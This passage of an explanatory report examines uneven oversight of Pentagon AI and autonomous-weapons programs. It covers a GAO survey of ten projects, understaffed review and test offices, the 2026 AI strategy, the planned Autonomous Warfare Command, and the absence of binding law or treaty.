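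EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest account of the survey behind the review. Between June 12 and August 14, 2025, the auditors questioned ten parts of the Department, such as military services and defense agencies, about one AI project each. The projects were at different stages, and every one of the ten organizations had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance. The answers on risk, requirements and monitoring were less reassuring:

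| Subject | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the tenets | 4 had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |

The six teams in the first row that identified risks may well be the more careful group, since they have at least looked for them. The four that found none are more worrying, unless their projects were harmless or had barely begun.

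The lack of matching requirements matters because testers measure a system against its requirements. For example, if nobody has written down that a target-recognition program must warn its users when an identification is uncertain, testers have no reason to check for a warning, and the supplier has no contractual duty to add one.

The uncertainty about monitoring matters because a failure might begin without anyone noticing. KJZZ reports that the tenets encourage monitoring but don't require it. Under senior review, however, officials must verify that monitoring is in place before a weapon is fielded. Weapons exempt from the review don't get that check, but the service that owns them still has a general duty to watch for changes that call for more tests.

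Not all ten projects would fall under the directive. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a summary of the review in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, lists several that could become parts of weapons: sensors that would help a future infantry fighting vehicle track enemy drones, target recognition for unmanned vessels, and a system that lets drones from different makers operate together. It also lists AI agents for Cyber Command, which the directive would exclude as cyberspace capabilities, and software that monitors objects in orbit, which is probably not part of a weapon.

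The sample is too small to support any claim about the Department as a whole, as the auditors cautioned. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Even if the auditors had picked their ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share from about 7 to 65 percent. The survey also relied on what officials reported about their own projects, and it came before the Department's January 2026 AI strategy.

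### The office responsible for responsible AI

The Responsible AI Division, which supports the whole Department of Defense, had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that officials thought it unlikely they would fill the others while the office was being restructured. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete.

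In senior review, officials check that a weapon is consistent with the 2022 plan, but the Department has left 45 percent of that plan unfinished. How much this weakens the check depends on which parts are missing. An unfinished training course would matter much less than an unfinished method for testing whether AI is robust.

The division also runs the Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the Department discuss common problems. The council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the staff were busy with guidance on generative AI and other work. Four organizations told the auditors that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* gives differing interpretations of the guidance as an example of what the council is supposed to resolve. One service might take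 "governable" to require an automatic cut-off, while another might accept a crew member watching a screen.

The auditors recommended that the Department give the council a charter and address the shortage of staff. The Department agreed with both recommendations, but they remain open, and GAO can't compel it to act. The auditors therefore asked Congress to consider ordering the Department to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to specify which offices handle which parts of AI collaboration. Representative Don Bacon had made a similar complaint in May 2025, saying the Department often suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

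### A smaller test office and a new chain of command

In 2025 the Department cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half. The directive still gives the Director the same work, including setting standards for realistic trials, approving test plans for major programs and judging whether the weapons the office oversees have met the standards. Much of the retesting after a software update happens only "as directed by" the Director. An overworked office can therefore weaken the rules, without breaking them, by not getting around to ordering those tests.

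In August 2025 the Department also moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who had reported to the Deputy Secretary, under the under secretary for research and engineering. This could help the two officials write testable requirements for the AI principles, which the directive makes their joint responsibility. But the AI chief must also evaluate the AI in autonomous weapons and advise the Secretary of Defense about it. An AI chief who doubts a weapon that the under secretary wants to approve would now have to contradict a superior to give that warning.

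### What the 2026 strategy and doctrine change

The January 2026 AI strategy changed the emphasis of the guidance around the directive but not the directive's text. According to GAO, the strategy clarified that Responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. It also made model objectivity a main criterion for buying models. Neither point concerns how often a system fails or whether anyone can stop it. Hegseth ordered the AI office to align existing policy guidance with the strategy, presumably including the guidance the office must issue under the directive on what counts as a testable requirement.

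The strategy also sets a 30-day "model parity" requirement, meant to get new commercial models to users quickly. Ten live trials a day for 30 days would give 300 trials and, if none failed, an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 100. That may be acceptable for software that drafts reports, but it would be too high for software that selects targets near civilians. The deadline doesn't exempt weapons from the directive's tests.

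The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates a possible need for "completely autonomous systems", but it can't authorize a weapon that senior officials have not approved, because Directive 3000.09 requires joint doctrine to comply with it. The doctrine may well increase the number of weapons that the services want approved.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that speed and caution don't conflict. He told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing shows troops what a system can and can't do. This is convincing for failures that hurt the user, since no commander wants a drone that crashes, but less so for failures that hurt other people. A unit may consider a weapon very effective if it destroys many enemy trucks, even if it occasionally destroys a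 civilian bus.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new command to build and supply autonomous systems for the whole military (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command is still a concept, with a target date of October 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Project Agincourt, an initiative led by the Department's portfolio manager for unmanned systems, is preparing for it. Two months after the announcement, the project's leaders were setting near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

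The project's approach to evidence differs from the directive's. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as writing that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". Combat is in one way the best possible test, because a real enemy invents countermeasures. But it reveals a wrong engagement only after it has happened, and the unit may never learn that the truck it destroyed was carrying civilians.

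The directive already distinguishes fielding from competitions and exercises, so a new drone can take part in those without the second approval. Using it in combat is fielding, so the officials must approve it first unless it is exempt or has a waiver. The Department can then use combat performance to help decide how many drones to buy, but not to decide whether the drone was ready to field.

The command could also change who does the testing. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority for operational tests, and National Law Review expects an existing task force to handle the operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems in the meantime. The organization that wants to use a weapon would then also judge whether it works. The independent test director's office could correct for this, but it now has about half its former staff.

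The directive assigns the duties of designing and testing weapons to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies, while other combatant commands appear mainly as users. A new command that developed its own weapons would not clearly have those duties unless the update added it to the list.

The Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028. Many of these may need senior review, which the same few officials would have to conduct. If reviews back up, the services will have a stronger incentive to classify weapons as semi-autonomous or to ask for waivers.

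### Policy without a treaty or statute behind it

Human Rights Watch's most basic criticism is that the directive is policy, not law. In NSPM-11, the president needed only one sentence to order it rewritten. The memorandum also rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum-25, and its associated guidance. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that accountability for AI now rests with the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. No regulator can object if the chain of command relaxes a requirement.

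Because the policy is easy to change, the Department can also tighten it without a vote in Congress. In 2023, for example, it ruled out treating every tank of one model as a "specific target group", which brought more weapons under senior review. The law of war binds American forces whatever the directive contains, but it governs whom they may attack and with what precautions. It doesn't require two rounds of approval by senior officials or further tests after a software update, so those safeguards depend on the directive.

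A treaty would be harder to change, but one is unlikely soon. In November 2026, more than 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss rules for autonomous weapons. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. Because every member had to agree, the conference settled on two more years of work on proposals that may be optional. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch objected that the technology is advancing quickly.

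The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year and a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. The directive contains no such ban. It exempts lethal autonomous weapons from senior review only if they target materiel. A weapon designed to select and attack people must go through that review, and the policy allows the Department to field it if the officials approve it or the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver.
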